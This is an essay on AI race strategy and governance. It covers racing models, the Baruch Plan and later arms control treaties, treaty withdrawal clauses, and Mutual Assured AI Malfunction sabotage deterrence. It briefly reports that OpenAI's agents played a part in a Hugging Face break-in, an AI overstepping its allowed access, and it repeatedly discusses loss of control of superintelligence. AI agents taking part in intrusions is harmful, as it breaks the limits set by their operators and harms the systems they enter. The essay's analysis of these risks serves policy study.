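The argument about war has a gap, because the United States could race without believing that China is racing now. It may only expect China to start later. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Chinese leaders had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, and he wanted the United States to secure a lead before they did. This position is consistent, but it works only while Chinese leaders stay uninterested, and a giant American project would be hard for them to ignore. A defender of racing can also reply that American nuclear weapons would still deter an attack during the project. Katzke and Futerman answer that a government facing permanent defeat might accept the risk of retaliation.

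The claim about control also needs more than the two premises. Losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous almost by definition, but the likelihood of losing control depends on how the system gains its power. A defender could argue that a lead might grow gradually, with enough time to test each new model. Katzke and Futerman consider that unlikely, because rivals would see the danger coming and copy much of the technology. They take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

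Aschenbrenner answers the worry about power at home by arguing that the US military could already seize power by force, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He would require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, and he thinks leaving superintelligence to company executives would be worse. But his own account of AI dictatorship relies on machines that never refuse an order, and an American president with such machines would not need the officers' cooperation either. Amodei takes this problem more seriously, ranking democracies with advanced AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the possible abusers he worries about. He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and suggests that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for them.

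Katzke and Futerman therefore make a good case that racing is dangerous on the racers' own assumptions, but this alone does not show that restraint is safer. In their own example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival would then choose the 10% risk and go ahead.

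The example leaves out the danger of war. If racing also carried an independent 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would be the better choice. Holding back would also be better if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. Racers and their critics disagree largely about these numbers, which nobody knows how to measure.

### How a race wears away safety

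The best-known mathematical model of this problem comes from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone.

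Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might reason in line with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which corresponds to an enmity of 1. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered whether an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

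Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.3. With an enmity of 1, the follower gains nothing from the leader's victory, so it will overtake whenever *s* is above 0.3. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the follower gets half the value of a safe outcome even when it loses. The leader can then raise its safety to 0.6 without being overtaken. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

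The formula supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a larger lead increases safety, but it also implies that halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A strategy that enlarges the lead but convinces the rival that defeat means destruction could therefore fail to improve safety.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know all capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead, so teams in a close race give up nearly all their precautions. The average lead is only one third, which raises the average chance of disaster to 67%. More competitors can also add to the danger.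 When no team knows any capabilities, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

This result doesn't mean that states should hide what they are doing. The teams in the model cannot attack each other, check each other's safety measures or agree to stop. The result concerns information about who is ahead, while an agreement would depend on each party knowing whether the others are keeping it.

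### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt. In a 2025 paper, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND instead modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs in each game. The trust-dilemma payoffs are Katzke and Futerman's. The prisoner's-dilemma payoffs are illustrative, not RAND's, and differ from the others in only one number.

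| Game and choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 12 | 1 |

The games differ only in the payoff for racing while the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 12, which is more than the 10 for holding back too. In the trust dilemma, it is 2, because the winner still risks war, loss of control and dictatorship.

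Katzke and Futerman argue that imperfect checks could sustain restraint in a trust dilemma. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. This threshold rises as winning looks more attractive. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and an agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing cheaters.

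Governments may also face different strategic dilemmas. If Washington is confident that it can control superintelligence and Beijing is not, Washington may face a prisoner's dilemma while Beijing faces a trust dilemma. Beijing would then be right to doubt American restraint and might race for that reason alone.

### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, because they do not see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and because China does not talk or act in public as if it were in a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The most dangerous fiction* (2026), which concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from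 technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and can profit from policies aimed at beating China.

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader turn its lead into a lasting global advantage. He doubts, however, whether China is pursuing that goal.

There is some evidence on the other side. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and they cite a report that its chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective. But a company's ambition doesn't show that its government has a project with the same aim. American companies also aim for superintelligence, while their government lets Nvidia sell chips to China. The small gap between the two countries' models doesn't settle the question either, because a country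 can stay close behind by copying the leader's methods without trying to overtake it.

China's public statements are weak evidence, since a government planning a secret bid would not announce it. Satellite images of data centres and records of chip and power equipment purchases would be more informative, if Katzke and Futerman are right that such a project would be hard to hide.

Aschenbrenner's case did not depend on China already racing in 2024, because he predicted that it would start once its leaders saw what AI could do. He thought it could then compete by stealing American algorithms and building power plants faster. He noted that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race would instead be what starts China racing. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United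 States goes ahead because it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence. An American crash programme could raise that chance, which would then seem to justify the programme.

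## What nuclear and other arms control shows

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer its rivals a deal once it is clearly ahead. The United States made a similar offer in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs, proposing to give them up if all other countries accepted international control of the technology. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later.

The idea of international control of nuclear weapons dates from the Second World War. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate before an arms race began. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the president mostly came away with the idea that Bohr might be a security risk. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made such proposals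 respectable, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to work out a plan.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The US State Department asked five consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was its atomic expert. They worked for a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, so historians call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

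In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors. Much of the work needed for atomic power is the same as the work needed for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they didn't know. The group also doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work. Above all, they thought that national rivalry would defeat any system of inspection, because a state that suspects others of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too.

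The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every mine, separation plant and plutonium reactor. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, operate small research reactors and run some kinds of power station under licence.

This arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine is breaking the rules, whatever they plan to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light". Such a signal was possible only because uranium was indispensable to atomic energy. They wrote that control would have been vastly harder if scientists had been able to get atomic energy from clay or iron.

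The weakest part was the line between safe and dangerous activities. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power. They admitted that a country could undo this with a large effort, and estimated that turning one power reactor's fuel into a few weapons would take two or three years. Other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical, and it never worked as hoped. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it a gamble on a speculative technical fix, and think people could plausibly have seen the problem at the time.

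The consultants also proposed spreading the Authority's plants across many countries, so that if the Authority collapsed, no government would gain a lead over the others by seizing the plants on its own soil. But this would bring every host country closer to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but twelve months or less if it seized a working plant. Acquiring a forbidden capability before others can respond is called breakout.

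### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom President Harry Truman chose largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made their plan tougher. The consultants had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. He argued that a violator could build a bomb before a long debate ended. He also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium and left more of the mining to private companies.

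Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the clause removing the veto "unrealistic". Acheson also thought it was beside the point, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to threaten war, whatever the voting rules. Baruch had therefore provoked a dispute over a clause that gave the United States little but would have removed the Soviet Union's main protection in an organisation where the United States and its friends had a large majority.

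The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order of the steps. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, adds that each country would have six months to pass its own laws against violations. Measures to ensure compliance would come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

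### Who should go first

Each side's plan required the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to the uranium survey while the United States kept its bombs, and could keep making more, until the control system worked. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their uranium and of their scientific progress. The plan asked them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have stopped halfway and kept the information. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy the bombs that offset the Soviet army in Europe, with only a promise in return.

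Negotiators often solve such problems by dividing a deal into small steps of equal value. This was difficult in 1946 because one side was giving up weapons, which it could rebuild, while the other was giving up secrets, such as where its factories were, and could not take them back once its rival knew them.

The Soviet position did move a little. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that a scientific adviser warned Moscow in October 1946 that it appeared to oppose all verification (any way of checking that parties keep an agreement). In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This is weak evidence that he wanted a deal, because he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would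 not have given up the bomb.

On December 31, 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposal, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

### Why international control failed

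Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because it faced several independent obstacles. The hardest to remove was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed where American bombers should strike.

The Soviet Union had grounds for this fear. Several American generals and writers favoured attacking it before it had an atomic bomb. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic facilities with atomic weapons unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Such an attack would have been hard to carry out, because American planners did not know where the targets were and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947.

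In 1946, arms control would have required the Soviet Union to give up substantial sovereignty, because inspections would have exposed a nuclear programme that had secrecy as one of its main defences. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls the surrender of sovereignty in arms control "largely symbolic", which does not fit this case. Inspections could pose the same problem for AI if a state feared that inspectors would map its data centres for a saboteur.

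Neither government wanted control badly enough, either. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. He believed the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that they controlled 97% of world output. A country that expects to keep its lead that long has little reason to give it up. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, had estimated in 1944 that others could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

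Groves's estimate prevailed partly because he controlled the secret information that others would have needed to challenge it. Secrecy also misled the Americans about their own arsenal. A January 1946 war plan assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it striking that the United States seriously discussed giving up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. They credit the shock of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists. But much of the support was shallow. Some officials backed international control because the public liked it, or because they expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Others wanted to keep atomic policy in their own department. For AI agreements, this suggests that officials' enthusiasm early in negotiations is a poor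 guide to what their government will finally accept.

This is only one case, and historians know the American side of it much better than the Soviet side. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest a few changes that might have made a difference, including rough equality of power, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The United States and China are closer to equal today, since the seven-month gap between their AI models is much smaller than the gap between a country with the bomb and one without it.

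### Agreements that held and agreements that failed

Later treaties were less ambitious. They left nuclear technology in national hands and restricted particular weapons or particular countries.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them, while the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Lilienthal's consultants had declared a system close to this one hopeless, but it has done better than they would have expected. About 190 states have joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Finke argues that governments accepted such intrusive inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger.

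India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The treaty requires inspections only for members that have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Its record therefore shows that inspectors can help restrain weaker states, but provides much less evidence about whether the strongest states would accept the same restraint. An agreement on advanced AI would have to bind two of those states, the United States and China.

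The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bound the great powers, but it had no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

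No state has ever withdrawn from this convention, but that is weak evidence of success, because a member that can cheat with little risk of detection has no need to leave. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of violations, and Russia accuses the United States.

Missiles are much easier to verify than biological weapons, since a state can watch a rival's missile deployments from outside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to escape retaliation. It lasted thirty years, until the United States openly withdrew in 2002 because President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. Verification could not have prevented the withdrawal, because one party no longer wanted the restraint.

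The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 cut the number of nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow could launch, and it had sophisticated verification. Both kept so many weapons that, as Aschenbrenner noted, a little cheating would not have mattered much. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of violating the treaty, which has since expired. Inspections can show whether the other side is complying, but they require two governments that still want to cooperate.

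The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 may be the closest precedent for a compute cap, an agreed limit on the compute used to train any one AI system. It set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet, such as the size of battleships and the calibre of their guns. Navies then put more effort into cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. AI developers under a compute cap could similarly keep improving their data and algorithms. Finke considers the treaty a relative success, although several members broke its spirit or its terms before Japan ended it.

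These cases suggest that agreements between rivals last longer when each can see what the other is doing and when a little cheating would not decide a war. The evidence is rough, because states may agree to inspections mainly where they have little to hide. An agreement to stop short of superintelligence would meet neither condition if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

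### How states leave treaties

A withdrawal clause lets a member leave legally. Most of the arms treaties above use nearly the same wording, which allows a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests". The state judges for itself whether this has happened. It must then wait for a notice period to end, which gives the other members time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its exit.

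| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice required | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years, no reason needed | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Ended when the United States left in 2002 |
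| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | In force; no withdrawals, but secret violations |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal, not the six months given in Finke's survey. North Korea first gave notice in 1993 but reversed its decision before the period ended. When it left for good in 2003, it blamed American hostility and a resolution by the inspection agency. The United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, yet North Korea went on to test nuclear weapons.

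Negotiators could leave out a withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member could then usually leave only if all the others agreed, or if circumstances had changed fundamentally in a way nobody had foreseen. Finke warns that a government with no legal way out is more likely to break the agreement, or may never sign it. Strict terms are easier to obtain from states with little to give up. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice and blocks withdrawal during a war, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

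Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. About 28% of the 86 international agreements that other researchers examined had shorter notice periods.

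A short notice period protects members against outsiders, but it gives them less warning when another member withdraws. Suppose one member already has a large data centre that it uses to run permitted models. It could give notice, prepare for four months and start a forbidden training run the day after. The run might take only another month. The other members would be safe only if they had similar data centres ready. The same reasoning led Lilienthal's consultants to propose spreading atomic plants around the world. If no outsider could compete, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

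He also found that none of the treaties he surveyed specifies when its work would be finished and its limits could end entirely. Proposals for an AI treaty have to address this, because most are meant to let development resume once it is safe.

### How AI resembles and differs from nuclear technology

Atomic energy and AI both offer large benefits and military power, and both developed out of complex, fast-moving science. Both raised fears of catastrophe and an arms race while experts still disagreed about what the technology could do. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore consider the early nuclear years worth studying, but they also list many differences, some of which would damage one kind of agreement much more than another.

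**A scarce physical input.** *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that depend on specific, unevenly distributed materials. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI and the main reason to think states could control it at all. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, while no discovery has let a country build an atomic bomb without fissionable material. A fixed compute cap would therefore become less restrictive over time. Groves's failure to corner the uranium supply also suggests that chip controls may not hold back a determined rival for decades.

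**Civilian value.** There were no atomic power stations in 1946, so an international monopoly would have cost companies and consumers little. AI is already used across the economy, on the same chips that could train a dangerous model. Owning a large data centre therefore cannot serve as a warning sign, or "red light", as owning a uranium mine could have. This is most damaging to plans for international ownership. Researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), but some have explicitly revived the Acheson-Lilienthal model of international control for AI.

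AI resembles biological weapons more than missiles in that its capabilities are hard to observe. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion and photograph missile sites, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what a model inside it can do. This is a problem for a treaty that limits capabilities, and also for deterrence by sabotage, which requires a government to know when a rival is getting close to dominance.

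**Software that can be copied.** Soviet spies stole valuable information from the American bomb project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories, whereas stolen AI weights are the finished product. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that key ideas would leak even from a project as heavily guarded as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Rivals would then stay close behind, which weakens Aschenbrenner's plan for the leader to spend part of its lead on safety research. Copying also makes disarmament harder to confirm. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a warhead, but when a country deletes a model, they cannot easily rule out a hidden copy.

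Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, but private firms are developing advanced AI. A government that signs an AI treaty must also restrain these firms, which may lobby against the treaty or move their work elsewhere. The government might not even know what the firms are doing, since OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. Talks between the US and China are easier to arrange than a treaty with many members, but both governments would still have to make their promises binding on companies at home.

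**Unclear thresholds.** Researchers have no clear measure of when an AI system becomes too dangerous. With nuclear weapons, physicists can estimate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and everyone can tell whether a test has worked. An AI treaty can use training compute as a substitute, but it may then ban harmless systems and allow harmful ones. A threat of sabotage also needs a clear threshold, or one side may cross it without realising.

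The value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a state can reliably retaliate, so the two superpowers could safely make large cuts. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which extra AI capability would stop being useful. This undermines START-style agreements, in which both sides keep much of what they are limiting. If more capability always brings more power, neither side can be sure that the amount it has kept is enough.

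A few differences from the nuclear case favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests conflict less completely. The danger of losing control of AI could also help, because it gives even the state likely to win the race a reason to hold back that Stalin did not have with nuclear weapons.

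But governments would have to accept that AI is dangerous before they had seen it do serious harm. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities when diplomats discussed the Baruch Plan, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI may cause no comparable harm before governments have to decide. This matters most for the most demanding agreements, such as a halt to development or the transfer of national projects to an international body.

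## Deterrence by threatened sabotage: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires much less agreement between governments than a treaty would, because each great power only has to fear its rivals' AI projects and be able to disrupt them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data.

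*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives to MAIM. If governments left AI companies alone, terrorists could obtain dangerous systems. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check who was complying. Satellites would easily spot an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and China would act before it succeeded. Under MAIM, a government considering such a project expects its rivals to sabotage it and so does not start.

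### A prediction and a recommendation

The proposal predicts that great powers will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, any rival's bid for AI dominance. It recommends that they keep their own projects vulnerable to such sabotage and adopt practices that prevent it from starting a war.

The wording of the prediction varies. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers, but according to its summary they are only "already approaching" something like it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that presented the paper to a wider public, uses the phrase "may soon enter". In the interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks was more cautious still, explaining that he was describing where the world might be later, not what Chinese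 officials currently thought. The word "already" therefore fits only what states can do. In 2025 they could spy on and disrupt each other's AI projects, but deterrence also requires the builder to expect this and change its plans.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the previous steps hold. For simplicity, he takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

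- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China therefore carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, but the calculation shows how much the prediction depends on every step happening. Even if each step were 80% likely, the chance of all of them happening would be only about 50%.

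A government could accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. If American officials expected Chinese sabotage but preferred to win the race, they might fortify their data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

### What would provoke sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues aim the threat of sabotage at "destabilizing" AI projects, meaning those that could give one state dominance or end in loss of control. Their main example is an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defines this as "fully autonomous AI research and development", in contrast to current research, in which AI assists people. By that definition, Google DeepMind had not begun an intelligence recursion in October 2026, since people were still involved in most of its code changes. But a company could approach full autonomy gradually, which makes it hard to say when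 sabotage would be warranted.

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks imagined a company with about 200 researchers running 100,000 copies of an AI that can do their work, each at 100 times human speed. This would equal the labour of ten million researchers, although a shortage of chips for experiments would keep some of it from being used. He supposed this might produce superintelligence in about a year. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections for this process range from months to years, which is how long rivals would have to notice and respond.

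Some dangerous capabilities would give superpowers a reason to cooperate rather than sabotage each other. Hendrycks expects them to work together against the spread of AI that helps make biological weapons, because terrorists would gain more from it than superpowers. AI that can find hidden submarines or design an effective missile shield is different because it threatens a rival's nuclear deterrent. The gap between states matters more than the absolute level of their AI. If China's systems stayed nearly as good as America's, China would have much less reason to attack.

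### How rivals would learn of a project

Frontier data centres are the easiest thing to notice because they are enormous and give off a great deal of heat. Hendrycks also thinks that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing. But a satellite image cannot show whether the AI inside a data centre is conducting its own research, so rivals would also need spies and hackers. Hendrycks considers American AI companies almost completely transparent to China, because hackers could read their internal messages and Chinese officials could pressure employees with family in China.

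A government might know less than its rival about an AI project in its own country. Hendrycks imagines White House officials learning of a big Chinese project without knowing how far American companies have got, because the companies no longer have to tell them. He suggests that Congress require companies to give the US government whatever information they give the European Union. Without this information, the government could not restrain an American project that worried a rival, or reassure the rival about it.

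### From espionage to open attack

The possible responses form an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps from mild to severe:

1. **Espionage:** agents or hackers find out what the project is doing.
2. **Covert sabotage:** insiders or hackers quietly interfere with training, so that the finished system performs poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.
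3. **Overt cyberattack:** the attacker visibly disrupts a data centre or its power supply.
4. **Physical strike:** the attacker destroys data centres with conventional weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities:** the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that they are not advocating attacks. They hope the threat will be enough, according to the summary of their paper in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A government has little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that its rivals will disable before it is finished.

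The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, analyses this threat in *Refining MAIM* (2025) using the standard distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial means making the forbidden project likely to fail, while punishment also inflicts harm beyond the project itself. The first four steps of the ladder mostly involve denial, while broader hostilities are punishment.

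Suppose a project costs 200 and superintelligence is worth 1,000 to the state that builds it. The project stops being worthwhile once rivals have more than an 80% chance of stopping it. If rivals would also do 300 worth of other damage while the project was under way, that threshold falls to 50%. If superintelligence is worth 10,000, the thresholds are 98% without the other damage and 95% with it. Sabotage therefore has to be more reliable to deter a government that more strongly believes superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage.

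A state could try to protect its data centres from sabotage by moving them deep underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. Spending on concrete and cooling would also leave less money for chips, so a state that protected its project well might fall behind its rivals.

### How MAIM compares with nuclear deterrence

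The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two systems differ in nearly every element:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that could bring dominance or loss of control |
| What the response threatens | The attacker's cities and population | The AI project, and other assets only as a last resort |
| When the response comes | After the attack has begun | Before the project succeeds |
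| How much warning there is | Minutes, from satellites and radar | Perhaps months, from satellites and spies |
| What each side must preserve | Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike | The ability to observe and disrupt the other's project |
| What would undermine it | A disarming strike or an effective missile shield | A project that is hidden, well protected or very fast |
| How long it has to work | Indefinitely | Some years, until states can verify an agreement |

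Unlike MAD, which punishes an attack, MAIM stops a rival from acquiring a capability. Hendrycks and Khoja call this "preemption" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would normally call it prevention, because the state building the AI may not be about to attack anyone.

A nuclear power can wait until it is sure that an attack is under way, because its submarines will still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may have waited too long, so states have a reason to act on incomplete evidence.

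Mistakes on the lower steps would do less harm, however. A false alarm under MAD could kill millions of people, while covert sabotage of a harmless project might ruin one of a company's training runs. Threats of such sabotage are also easier to believe, because carrying them out is not suicidal. MAIM could survive repeated minor sabotage, as long as neither side escalated or reached superintelligence, whereas a single nuclear exchange would mean that MAD had failed.

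Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make MAD effective:

- Everyone can recognise the forbidden act.
- The defender can see an attack coming.
- The defender knows who launched it.
- The defender's forces survive the first strike.
- Retaliation almost certainly succeeds.
- The weapons stay under their owners' control.
- Both sides understand all this.

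They judge that MAIM lacks the first three and the last, and are unsure about the others. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need all seven. Sabotage does not have to follow an attack, so no force has to survive one. Sabotage can also deter a builder who never learns who was responsible, as long as the builder expects more sabotage.

The TIME article blurs this distinction by urging the United States to make clear that a destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". A saboteur who only wants to stop the project can end the attacks when the project ends. A threat to retaliate suggests a further penalty, so the builder would have less to gain by backing down.

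### Measures to keep the threat stable

Mutual assured destruction had to be maintained, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped by keeping both superpowers vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve a similar mutual vulnerability in AI. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the stability of such a system likewise depends on whether each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take nearly the opposite approach, seeking stability by making AI infrastructure more resilient so that a country can withstand an attack.

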